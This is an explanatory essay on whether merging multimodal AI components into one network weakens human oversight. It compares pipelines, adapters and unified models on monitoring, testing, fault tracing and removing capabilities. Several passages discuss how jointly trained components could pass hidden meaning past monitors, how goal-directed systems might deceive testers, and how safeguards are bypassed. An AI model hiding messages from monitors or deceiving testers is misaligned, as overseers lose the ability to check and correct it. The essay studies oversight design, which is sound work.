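# Whether unified multimodal models lose the oversight benefits of separable components

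## How multimodal systems are built and what overseers can inspect

Multimodal AI systems handle more than one kind of input or output (modality), such as text, images or speech. A chatbot that answers questions about a photograph is multimodal, and so is a program that draws a picture from a written description. Engineers build these systems in two broad ways, by joining separate models trained for separate jobs or by training a single network to do several of the jobs.

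The choice between separate models and a single network affects oversight, meaning people's ability to monitor a system, test its parts, trace its faults, and remove or disable its capabilities. Separate models pass information through interfaces, where someone can read, change or block it. A single network has fewer such points, and those that remain may carry only long lists of numbers. Researchers dispute how much oversight is lost in practice, and the loss depends heavily on how engineers build the system.

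### Tokens, layers and attention

Most current multimodal systems use the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into an embedding, a list, or vector, of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the vector at every position. Researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, and it generates text one token at a time. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and there are often billions of them.

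Attention moves information between positions. Within a layer, a weight A(i, j) sets how much position i takes from position j, and in a language model position i can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Suppose a photograph comes before a question about it in the sequence. The photograph can then affect the answer only if later positions attend to its tokens, or to tokens in between that already carry their content. Much of the research on the inner workings of these models consists of blocking attention between chosen positions and checking what the model can no longer do.

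Images must first be converted into a form the model can process. An encoder turns patches of the image into vectors. A tokenizer also matches each patch to an entry in a codebook, a numbered list of learned visual fragments, so that the image becomes a sequence of entry numbers. A transformer can predict those numbers the same way it predicts words, and a decoder then turns them back into pixels. Many newer systems instead generate images by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, using diffusion or a related method.

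### Four designs

In a pipeline, separately trained models pass finished outputs to one another. OpenAI built ChatGPT's early Voice Mode this way. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the transcript and wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that replies were slow, averaging 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 with GPT-4, and that the transcript lost tone of voice, background noise and any sign that several people were talking. The replacement, GPT-4o, handled text, images and sound in one network. The pipeline's transcript, however, was a complete written record of what the main model received from the user's speech.

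Image pipelines work the same way. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) connects a text-only language model to 22 separate vision models. In the paper's leading example, a user uploads a picture of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower with the same depth layout, drawn as a cartoon. The language model calls a depth estimator, then a generator that draws a new flower from the depth map, then a model that changes the style. The components pass their results to each other as text or image files.

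An adapter model uses a small trained connector to join a pretrained language model to a pretrained image or audio encoder, and usually produces only text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known examples, LLaVA. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a photograph into a set of visual features Z, and the connector, a single matrix W, multiplies them to give H = W·Z. The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so the language model can process them alongside the words of a question. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that a later version, LLaVA-1.5, uses 576 vectors per photograph, which the connector expands from 1,024 numbers each to 5,120.

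Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 instruction-response examples. This changed the language model somewhat. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so anyone who wants to study it can study ordinary CLIP.

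A unified model uses one main network, the shared backbone, to both understand and generate more than one modality. It is a native unified model if developers train it from scratch on mixed modalities instead of adapting a finished language model. Chameleon and Emu3 are the usual examples. Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512-by-512 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024), a follow-up design, and those image tokens share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text tokens. *Emu3* (2024) uses 4,096 tokens for an image of that size, from a codebook of 32,768. Its typical training document contains a caption, the image's resolution in plain text, and the image tokens, with special markers where the image begins and ends. Emu3's 32-layer backbone learns to predict the next token. In some documents the developers put the caption after the image, so predicting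 the next token also taught the model to describe images. Even Emu3 has one separate component, the image tokenizer, which the developers trained separately and which encodes every input image and decodes every output image.

Many unified models keep more than that separate. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses an encoder for images it has to understand and a separate tokenizer for images it has to draw. Each pathway has its own small adaptor into a shared transformer, which began as a pretrained language model. Drawing also has its own output stage. The earlier *Janus* (2024) explains that the two jobs need different levels of detail, so a single encoder has to compromise between them.

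BAGEL, from ByteDance, divides the backbone itself. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained language model and duplicated all its trainable parameters. The original set processes text and the images to be understood, while the copy processes only the tokens used for drawing. A fixed rule assigns each token to one set, so it is clear which parameters did the drawing. But tokens from both sides attend to one another at every layer. Deng and colleagues chose this design over linking a language model to an external image generator through a small adapter, which would squeeze the conversation into a few vectors and create an "explicit bottleneck". They rejected the adapter for the sake of performance, but it would have been an interface in the sense that matters for oversight, although one that carries vectors instead of words.

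Engineers have started separating the parameters again to improve performance. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Deng and colleagues got the best results from duplicating all the parameters, with the clearest gain in image generation. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained a fully shared network on both understanding and generation. Understanding improved slightly, but a score estimating how much people would like the generated images fell from 7.05 to 5.92. Giving the image-generation tokens their own branch removed the conflict. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes a general shift from fully shared backbones toward specialized visual pathways. SenseTime's *NEO-unify* removes both the image encoder and the separate image compressor but still keeps one branch for understanding and another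 for generation. This separation is at most a partial benefit for overseers, because it divides image understanding from image generation but doesn't distinguish dangerous kinds of generation from harmless ones.

### What papers mean by "unified"

The word "unified" has no settled meaning, and evidence about one kind of unified model may not apply to another. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, counts a model as unified if it supports at least one understanding task and at least one generation task. Janus, BAGEL, Emu3 and Chameleon all qualify. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), a study of information flow, calls a model native only if it generates both text and images and its developers trained it from scratch, with no pretrained language model and no encoder already aligned with text. Janus doesn't meet this definition,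 which puts it in the same group as LLaVA.

| Model | Generates images | Starts from a finished language model | In the safety benchmark | In the information-flow study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | Yes | Outside the definition | Non-native |
| Janus | Yes | Yes | Unified | Non-native |
| BAGEL | Yes | Yes | Unified | Not studied |
| Chameleon | Yes | No | Unified | Native |
| Emu3 | Yes | No | Unified | Native |

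Other authors use "unified" even more loosely. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts even a language model that calls an outside image tool as a generalized unified model, a definition that would include Visual ChatGPT. It classifies BAGEL as an end-to-end model, but also as a decoupled one when it runs in two stages. In *The Scalability of Simplicity*, Lei, Wang and colleagues use "unified" to mean that a model reads raw pixels without a separate vision encoder. "Native" is just as ambiguous. Wu, Diao and colleagues use it for models that take in and output pixels directly, yet they developed their own native model from a pretrained language model.

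Commercial systems are even harder to classify. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of GPT-4o's own architecture, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series, but Deng and colleagues note that the techniques behind GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 remain undisclosed. Newer systems are also not always more unified. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes GPT-Live, a voice system that pairs a model that listens and speaks with a separate reasoning model, which it uses for harder questions.

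### Four benefits of separate parts

Separate components may help oversight in four ways, and a system can provide one of these benefits without the others.

The most familiar way to inspect a system is to read what passes between its parts. OpenAI's engineers valued this enough to rebuild it for GPT-Live, whose design had removed it. The voice model works on continuous sound, but parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure are still built for separate written messages from user and assistant. A server therefore uses partial transcripts to work out who is speaking and assembles a text record alongside the conversation. In the old pipeline, GPT-4 received only the transcript. In GPT-Live, the sound goes straight into the voice model, so a mistake in the text record can mislead a monitor without changing what the user hears.

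Overseers can test a component alone by giving it inputs with known correct answers and scoring its outputs before connecting it to the rest of the system. They can test a transcription model on recordings with known transcripts, and LLaVA's frozen encoder in the same way. But components that do well in these tests can still work badly together. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniSAFE*, a second safety benchmark, that a harmless instruction and a harmless photograph can combine into a harmful picture, which a test of either input by itself will miss.

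When a pipeline produces a faulty output, engineers can trace the fault to a component. If the red flower has the wrong shape, an engineer can open the saved depth map and see whether the depth estimator or the generator caused the error. The same separation between components makes training harder. Wen and colleagues observe that early pipelines made it difficult to assign credit for a result across modalities, a step that end-to-end training needs in order to improve every part at once.

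The last benefit is being able to remove or disable a capability. Whoever runs Visual ChatGPT can install fewer than its 22 vision models, an option described in its paper as a way to save computing resources. Without an image generator, the system cannot draw. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with text output only, it withheld speech until later but did not remove the network's ability to produce it. Withholding an output works only while the developer controls access, so it fails if the parameters leak. BAGEL is an intermediate case. Deleting its drawing parameters should end image generation and leave its ability to read text and pictures intact, even though nobody can read what the two halves exchange.

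### One photograph, three systems

If a user uploads a photograph of a woman holding a coffee cup and asks to replace the cup with a bottle of wine, an overseer of any of the three designs can see, understand and block the request, the photograph and the finished picture. Companies already put checks at these points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens requests before generation, and a monitor that examines the input text and images and the output picture. Of the prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden images from the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% led to safe pictures, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe image. None of these checks requires looking inside the network. The three designs differ in what an overseer can see between the request and the result.

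A pipeline like Visual ChatGPT saves the photograph under a unique filename. The language model never receives the picture itself, only a short invented exchange stating that the file has arrived, which an overseer can easily read. The language model then writes out which tool it wants to use, on which file, and with what instruction. Here it calls the object-replacement tool and names the cup and the bottle. This is the most useful moment for a check, because the plan is in words and the tool hasn't run yet. A monitor can refuse the call or change it. The tool then edits the file and saves the result under a name that records the operation and the source picture, so an investigator can later trace the sequence of edits. Oversight is still limited because each model's internals are numbers rather than readable text. The Visual ChatGPT paper also warns that the language model may invent filenames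 or facts, so a readable message can be false.

LLaVA cannot output images, so an adapter model like it needs a separate image editor to change a photograph. The encoder first converts the photograph into vectors. An overseer can copy, alter or block these vectors, but without further analysis a person cannot tell from 576 rows of numbers that the photograph shows a woman or a cup. The same is true of the connector's output, which has the same format as word embeddings but does not consist of words. The language model then writes an instruction for the editor, such as "replace the cup in her right hand with a bottle of red wine", and a monitor can read or block it before the editor acts. In some systems, a small network instead translates the vision-language model's internal vectors and feeds them directly to an image generator, a design that *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified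 Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls shallow fusion. An overseer can still cut this connection, but it carries no text for a person to read.

The third case is a native unified model with Emu3's layout that developers have trained to edit images. The tokenizer turns the photograph into about 4,096 entry numbers. Each number means little by itself, but an overseer with the decoder can turn the full set back into a close copy of the photograph and check what went in. The backbone then processes the request and the image tokens together, and this is the stage overseers can inspect least. The decision about what to change forms in vectors spread over 32 layers and thousands of positions, and the model never has to put it into words. An overseer with access to the parameters can still intervene. For example, an attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero so that some tokens can no longer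 read others. Serra and colleagues used it to show that Chameleon and Emu3 send much of an image's meaning to the text through one token. However, this is a laboratory technique and much less direct than reading a message. Finally, the model emits new image tokens, which the decoder turns into a picture that anyone can inspect and block before the user sees it.

Developers can restore a readable instruction between reasoning and image generation. Wu, Diao and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on image edits that require reasoning, using the same starting model and training examples. In one system, a planner wrote an explicit edit instruction and a separate executor carried it out. In the other, a single model wrote the instruction and then drew the picture. The single model scored 18.88 against 16.66 on one benchmark and 68.33 against 66.48 on another, although the two-part system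 did better on the logical puzzles in the first. Separating the planner from the executor therefore lowered overall performance, but not by much on this evidence, which comes from a small model. A monitor can read the instruction in both systems. In the two-part system, the executor receives the planner's reasoning only through that instruction, so an overseer who rewrites it changes everything the planner contributed. In the single model, the image tokens can also attend to what the network computed while producing the instruction, so the picture may depend on information the instruction leaves out.

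One view is that merging separate models into a single network loses oversight, because people can no longer read messages between the models or remove individual parts. Another is that little oversight is lost, because the separate models were already opaque inside and checks on requests and finished outputs still work. A third is that developers must train the single network to keep chosen capabilities in separate compartments that people can monitor or remove.

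## The case that merging components weakens oversight

The argument that merging components weakens oversight is about what people can do at the boundaries between them, not whether each one is transparent inside. Its strongest form has four premises.

1. Because each component has one bounded job, people can check it by itself. This supports testing.
2. If components send each other messages in words, people can log each message, and check or change it before the next component acts. This supports monitoring. It also helps engineers trace a fault to the first component whose message was wrong.
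3. If only one component has a capability, leaving that component out removes the capability.
4. A single network trained to do all the jobs lacks these boundaries. The jobs share parameters, and information moves between them as vectors.

If the premises hold, merging weakens oversight unless developers rebuild the boundaries or find a substitute for them. A system can satisfy some premises but not others. For example, people can test LLaVA's image encoder alone or leave it out, but it sends vectors that nobody can read. Premise 2 is the most demanding because it requires the messages to be readable, to carry everything that passes between the components, and to use words that mean the same thing to the receiving component as to a human reader.

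### Services and open agencies

Eric Drexler made a detailed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each do bounded tasks, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Researchers had often pictured very advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler's services could together do whatever a general agent could, and one of the services would be developing new ones.

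In this model, engineers test components both separately and once assembled, and they reuse well-tested components for vision or language understanding in new products. They can limit what information a component receives and retains even if they don't understand its internal representations. Independent systems can also check one another's work. Drexler adds that a system with its own goals might have an incentive to deceive its testers, a problem they avoid by testing components alone, such as a model that only predicts human preferences.

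That last reason applies only weakly to multimodal models. Drexler was comparing bounded services with goal-directed agents. Combining sight and speech in one network doesn't by itself give the network goals, and the language model in a pipeline could just as easily have them. His points about testing and reuse apply more directly, because they require only that a component be separate.

In a later essay, Drexler described how such systems could carry out consequential projects in an arrangement he calls an open agency. Some AI systems propose plans, others help people compare and select them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with limits on time and money. The plan must be described in a form that other systems can act on, whereas a single agent might keep its plan internal. People may also be able to read the description, though Drexler adds "with caveats".

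Drexler also writes that the open agency "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that large general models could fill any or all of them. One unified model could therefore take several roles. Asked to replace a coffee cup with a bottle of wine, it could write an editing plan in one run, criticize the plan in a second, and draw the picture in a third. If the drawing run receives only the photograph and the approved plan, the earlier reasoning can reach it only through text that a person can read and change.

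Developers could thus still monitor a single network if it performed each role in a separate run. They could not remove its ability to draw, however, because the network keeps that ability in every run. A critic that shares all its parameters with the planner is also likely to share its blind spots, and Drexler wants critics to be diverse and independent. On this account, much of the damage to monitoring comes from merging the roles into one uninterrupted process, which developers can avoid even when they merge the networks.

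### A design modeled on the cortex

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) applies the argument to perception. The brain's cortex has regions that specialize in faces, motion or color, and Luthra proposes a similar division for AI. Separate pretrained encoders would process speech, images and text and map them into a shared vector space. A controller would select which modules to use. A reasoning module would then form a hypothesis about the input and send predictions back to the encoders, which would use them to revise their output.

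Luthra argues that a failure in one module would not destabilize the rest, that engineers could inspect and debug each module's output, and that they could add a module without retraining the whole system. These claims support the case for testing and removing modules more than for monitoring them, because the modules would still exchange vectors. Feedback between modules could also make faults harder to trace. If the reasoning module predicts French and biases the speech encoder toward French, a mistake about what someone said could have started in either module.

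As a proof of concept, Luthra examined representations inside Mistral-7B, a text-only language model, rather than building this system. Luthra gave the model 200 short text prompts, 50 in each of four domains labeled vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning. For each prompt, Luthra recorded the residual stream at the last token, partway through the network, as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Luthra then trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors. These small networks each describe a vector using a few active features from a larger learned set, then reconstruct the vector from those features. One condition used a single autoencoder with 1,024 features for all prompts. The other used a separate autoencoder with 256 features for each domain, and Luthra assigned the prompts by their known labels.

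The main measure was how consistently prompts from the same domain activated the same features. Luthra measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of features active for both prompts in a pair divided by the number active for at least one. Average overlap within a domain was 55.7% with the single autoencoder and 71.1% with the four separate ones. The gain ranged from 3.8 percentage points for language to 25.4 for reasoning. However, only 6.2% of features were exclusive to one domain, compared with about 5.0% when Luthra assigned prompts at random.

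Some of the gain in overlap may come from using smaller feature sets, which give prompts fewer ways to differ. Luthra trained a single autoencoder with 256 features as a control and states in the main text that the gain persists at matched capacity. But according to the appendix, Luthra did not measure overlap for that control, so smaller feature sets could still explain some of the gain.

Even without this problem, the experiment would be weak evidence about multimodal oversight. The "vision" prompts were text, so no image or sound entered the model. Luthra also divided only the tool for describing Mistral-7B, not the model itself, so the experiment produced no component that anyone could monitor, remove or test alone.

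### Speech with and without a transcript

Speech offers a more direct comparison, because developers can choose between a pipeline and a model that takes in and produces sound directly. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the pipeline when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable. The developer's application can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and generate speech only after it has an approved answer. An earlier version also recommended pipelines for work that involves many approvals or needs durable transcripts, and speech-to-speech models for fast, natural conversation.

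A speech-to-speech model can answer without first transcribing what the user said. Developers can run a separate transcription model alongside it, but the transcript, like GPT-Live's text record, can differ from the voice model's interpretation. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the documentation for its voice toolkit, describes the transcript as a rough guide to the user's words and "not an exact copy of how the model interpreted the audio". It also warns that the transcript may arrive after the model has started to reply. If a user interrupts a reply, the toolkit doesn't keep a final transcript of that reply.

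The check before output also becomes weaker. By default, the toolkit checks the transcript of the model's reply every 100 characters and again at the end. Speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript, so the check often stops unsafe speech before the user hears it. A pipeline can be more reliable because it can withhold all sound until a check has approved the full answer. Developers using the speech-to-speech model can turn off automatic replies and check the user's words first. This restores the input check but adds a delay, and the check is still run on a transcript, whereas the model responds to the sound.

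In return, developers hope to gain speed and sensitivity to tone. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) criticizes pipelines for high latency and mismatches between their modules. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds between spoken input and the first sound of the reply. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, measured an average delay of 702 milliseconds on the hosted version. That is three times the theoretical delay, but still much shorter than the delay in ChatGPT's early voice pipeline.

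The evidence on tone is less favorable to merging. According to *OmniVinci* (2025), a model given sound directly keeps the speaking rate and emphasis that a transcript discards, and copes better with accents and background noise. But *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines built on the same language models and found that the pipelines did better in noise. Of the speech models, Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio did not. The speech models retained information about tone internally but failed to use it, which the paper attributes to their training objectives rather than their architecture. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mostly Chinese spoken conversation, likewise found that models struggled to adapt to vocal cues even when they could identify them.

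A missing transcript matters less if a model behaves as though it transcribes speech and then answers the text, because a separate transcript probably captures most of what determines its reply. The loss should grow as developers train models to respond to tone, hesitation or background sounds, because a separate transcript will omit more of what the model acts on.

### A readable stage inside a speech model

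Some speech models keep text as an intermediate stage. Qwen3-Omni has a "Thinker", which takes in sound and images and writes text, and a "Talker", which produces speech. The Qwen Team stopped passing the Thinker's internal representations of text to the Talker, partly so that safety filters could intervene on the written answer before the Talker spoke it. This gives overseers a place to intervene inside a system that its developers describe as a single model. But the Talker also receives audio and visual features, which help it match the tone of a conversation, and people can't read these features as they can the text.

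The next version brought text and speech closer together by interleaving their tokens in one stream, as *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes. At every point, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far must not exceed the ratio for the whole reply, so speech cannot get ahead of its text. A filter could still check words before the user hears them, but it would have to check unfinished sentences or delay the audio.

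Merging components can make it harder to remove a capability such as voice cloning. Qwen3.5-Omni can imitate a voice from a short sample that a user provides. The operator of a pipeline could install a speech synthesizer that has only a few fixed voices and cannot imitate anyone. An operator of Qwen3.5-Omni can refuse to pass voice samples to the Talker, the component that generates speech, but the Talker would still be able to imitate voices.

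Developers can also merge only part of the pipeline. The voice-agent tutorial suggests using Qwen3-Omni's Thinker for both listening and reasoning, then sending its text to an ordinary speech synthesizer. Developers can then still check the text before it is spoken, but they lose the guaranteed record of what the language model received.

### What a later transcript can recover

Another response is to transcribe the model's spoken output. This can reveal when a written log is wrong, because a model that outputs both text and speech may put different content in each. Li and colleagues transcribed each spoken reply and compared it with the model's own text. Their consistency score is one minus the error rate, counted in words for English and characters for Chinese. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar test and gives error rates between 1% and 4.3% for two small models, Mini-Omni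 and Mini-Omni2. These rates include transcription errors, so the models' own mismatch rates may be lower.

Models do worse on harder tasks. *OmniACBench* (2026) tested whether eight models could read a script aloud in a manner suited to spoken instructions and an image. Even apart from tone, the models often failed to reproduce the script's words. The text log alone is therefore an unreliable record of speech, and comparing it with a transcript of the audio is a useful safeguard. But this comparison happens after the model has generated the speech, so it can prevent harm only if the system delays playback. It also cannot show what information the model took from the user's voice.

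Some harms in audio do not show up in a transcript. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) list imitations of public figures, sexual content in a child's voice, and dangerous sounds that are not speech. Their safety filter therefore uses one component to examine the sound and another to examine a transcript. They tested it on more than 10,000 clips, but included unsafe clips only if a transcript-based filter had failed to flag them. The test collection shows that such harms exist, but not how often transcripts miss them in ordinary use. A pipeline also misses these harms if its operators check only the words.

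### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Drexler accepts that some combinations of stable components could behave in harmful and unexpected ways, though he expects this problem to be easier to manage than those posed by a self-modifying agent.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the right response can depend on information that a transcript omits. Someone says they have forgotten their keys and cannot get into the house. An adult may need a locksmith, while a child should call a parent and not wander off. In a pipeline, the recognizer could transcribe the child's words perfectly, the language model could give good advice for an adult, and the synthesizer could read it aloud clearly. Every component would pass its own test, but the child would get the wrong advice because the readable transcript left out the sound of their voice. Developers have to test the whole system in either design,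 but with a pipeline an engineer can compare the recording with the transcript and see what the transcript left out.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) raises a related objection about the system that coordinates the components. Combining bounded services to do new tasks may require a system with broad knowledge and the ability to plan. If that system pursues its own goals, it could use harmless services for harmful purposes. Multimodal pipelines have a modest version of this problem because one language model usually directs the other components. Separating speech recognition and image generation from that model does not divide its planning ability.

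Ngo also doubts that developers will keep interfaces readable, arguing that components whose roles and messages people can understand will be outcompeted by components that learn their own ways of working together. Calling components separate is not enough to make a system safer, he notes, since one could call each lobe of the human brain a service and the brain would be no safer. The recent evidence on performance is mixed. A single model slightly outscored a separate planner and executor in Wu, Diao and colleagues' image-editing tests, but the Qwen Team kept text between the Thinker and Talker and still reported strong results.

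Joint training could also undermine a readable interface without removing it. Suppose developers train a planner and an image generator together and reward both for the final picture. That reward does not require the planner's words to keep their ordinary meaning. A harmless phrase could come to signal a detail it does not mention, and a person reading the log would miss it. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, which would catch gibberish but not a fluent sentence with a second meaning.

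The risk that components will develop a private code depends on which component learns from which. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a Talker that the Qwen Team trained to adapt to the Thinker's internal representations and then improved using reward signals from the Thinker. In that last stage, the Thinker learned from human preferences, not from the Talker's performance, so training put little pressure on it to develop such a code. The pressure is greater in a system that rewards the sender of a message for what the receiver does with it. Overseers could look for a private code by paraphrasing messages before passing them on. If the result changes when the ordinary meaning has not, the original wording carried something that a reader would miss. Components that different developers trained separately have had no opportunity to learn a private code together, an advantage of traditional pipelines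 that a text interface inside a jointly trained model may lack.

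## The case that merging costs little oversight

No single author sets out the whole case that merging loses little oversight, but its parts appear in research on the insides of neural networks, developers' safety documents and work on detecting misuse. The argument is that adapter models never passed readable messages about an image, so merging doesn't take any away. Checks on requests and finished pictures work on any design, and a judge that sees picture and text together can catch harms that separate filters miss. Researchers are also learning to read a network's internal activity directly. These points mostly concern monitoring. They apply much less to removing a capability, because a check that blocks a picture leaves the network able to generate it.

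### The unreadable connector

The argument for separate components works best for pipelines, whose components exchange sentences. Adapter models also have separate components, but these exchange vectors. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, a single photograph reaches the language model as almost three million numbers. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA as aligning its visual tokens with the text space, but this doesn't turn them into words. A person can look up a word token because it starts as one of a fixed list of embeddings, whereas the connector's output can fall anywhere in the same space, including places that correspond to no word.

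The logit lens, a common tool, reveals little about such vectors. It takes a vector from a middle layer, runs it through the model's final prediction step, and lists the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, applied it to a language model that received a citation network through a connector and had to sort a scientific paper by topic. The predicted words changed from layer to layer at the text positions but hardly changed at the positions that held the projected network, where the tokens matched nothing in the vocabulary. This result applies to photographs only by analogy, and the published example covers one input.

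Xu and colleagues learned more by studying what the language model does with the vectors. They recorded the activity of 352,256 neurons, the individual units in part of each layer, while LLaVA-1.5 processed 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they kept the 50 examples that activated it most strongly and checked whether it had responded to image tokens, text tokens or both. Some neurons responded almost entirely to one kind of token, while others responded to both, usually for the same concept. For example, one responded to image patches showing doughnuts and to the word "doughnuts" in the model's description. They also had GPT-4o write explanations of what neurons respond to. To test the explanations of visual neurons, they had a second program mark the parts of a picture that matched the explanation, then compared those parts with the neuron's real activity.

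So people can recover some of what a photograph contributes to an adapter model's answer, but only by running an experiment on thousands of pictures, and the results show what a neuron responds to, not whether it affects the answer. Replacing LLaVA with Emu3 therefore loses no readable message about the input image, because LLaVA had none. The change may even help a little, because a person can decode Emu3's image tokens back into a picture. Agarwal also attributes part of the logit lens's failure to training, because adapter models never learn to predict the tokens that come through the connector. Emu3 learns to predict its image tokens, so the lens might work better there, although it would return codebook entries rather than words.

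One objection is that this argument compares unified models with the separate design that is hardest to monitor. A unified model loses the readable messages that pass between Visual ChatGPT's components. LLaVA keeps an encoder that engineers can test alone, and it can change a picture only by sending a written instruction to a separate editor. Compared with LLaVA, merging therefore loses the most oversight between the decision to draw something and the finished drawing.

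### Checks before and after generation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. This definition does not require the system to have separate components. A monitor with access to the request and the result can often work regardless of what happens between them.

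Developers of native image generation have relied on checks before and after generation from the start. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o describes three layers of protection. First, the chat model could refuse the request. If it called for an image instead, classifiers examined the text and any uploaded pictures and could block the call. After the network produced a picture, more classifiers checked it for child sexual abuse material, and a multimodal model trained to apply OpenAI's content rules reviewed it before the user saw it. None of the three layers examined the picture while it was being generated. But ChatGPT still treated image generation as a tool for the chat model to call, even though it was part of GPT-4o's own architecture, so OpenAI could intervene after the model decided to make an image and before generation began.

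ChatGPT Images 2.5 still relies on similar checks, and only 1.09% of the hostile prompts in OpenAI's test would have produced an unsafe picture that got past them. The safeguards stopped about 95% of unsafe pictures if every prompt they blocked would otherwise have produced one, and a smaller share if some of those prompts would have produced harmless pictures.

An operator can put the same checks around a pipeline and add others between its components, so the dispute is about how much the extra checks add when the outer ones work this well. They help most against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one unsafe picture. A company can suspend an account that keeps triggering its filters, but someone running a downloaded model has no account to suspend and can leave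 the filters out.

Outer checks also do little to explain a fault. Suppose a user asks to replace a coffee cup with a bottle of wine, and the finished picture shows a bottle of bleach. A monitor can block the picture, but it can't show whether the network misread the request, misidentified the object in the photograph, or got both right and drew the wrong thing. In Visual ChatGPT, an engineer could open the language model's tool call and see which bottle it specified.

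### Harm that lies in the combination

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of peanut biscuits and asks for a sign reading "nut-free" in front of the plate. Checked separately, the photograph shows only biscuits and the request looks like ordinary design work for a bakery. The danger to someone with an allergy is apparent only when a single filter checks both together.

Separate components can make such a connection harder to notice. Visual ChatGPT's language model receives a filename in place of the photograph, so it can't connect the sign with the peanuts unless it first calls a tool to describe the picture and the description includes the relevant details. A unified model processes the photograph and the request together, so it could make the connection and refuse. The same problem arises with sound, as in Agarwal's example of a speaker who uses positive words in a sarcastic tone. Someone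 who examines only the words will misjudge what the speaker meant and why a model that also processed the tone classified the remark as negative.

Agarwal extends the point to explanations of a model's behavior. A medical system might read a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and report pneumonia. One standard tool highlights hazy areas of the lungs, another highlights words in the notes, and both results look plausible, yet the system may have ignored the X-ray and relied on the words "common cold". Agarwal proposes testing for this by removing one input and measuring how the explanation for the other changes. An overseer could run this kind of test on a unified model because it only requires changing the inputs, not separating the components inside.

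A model can also judge a conversation it has just taken part in. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic does this with its Claude models. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. Anthropic has used the check since June 2026, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that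 other methods missed.

These figures measure agreement with another classifier, and they don't come from image generation. A 1% false-positive rate also produces many mistakes when harm is rare. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would yield about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so the priority score matters a great deal to reviewers. A model that judges its own work may also miss the same thing twice. If it missed the peanuts while drawing the sign, it may well miss them when assessing it.

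The better reply is that a multimodal monitor can judge picture and text together whether or not the generator is multimodal. A pipeline's operator can give such a monitor the original photograph, the request and the finished picture, and it will be just as able to detect the peanuts. The argument therefore gives no reason to merge the components that the monitor checks.

### Reading activity inside the network

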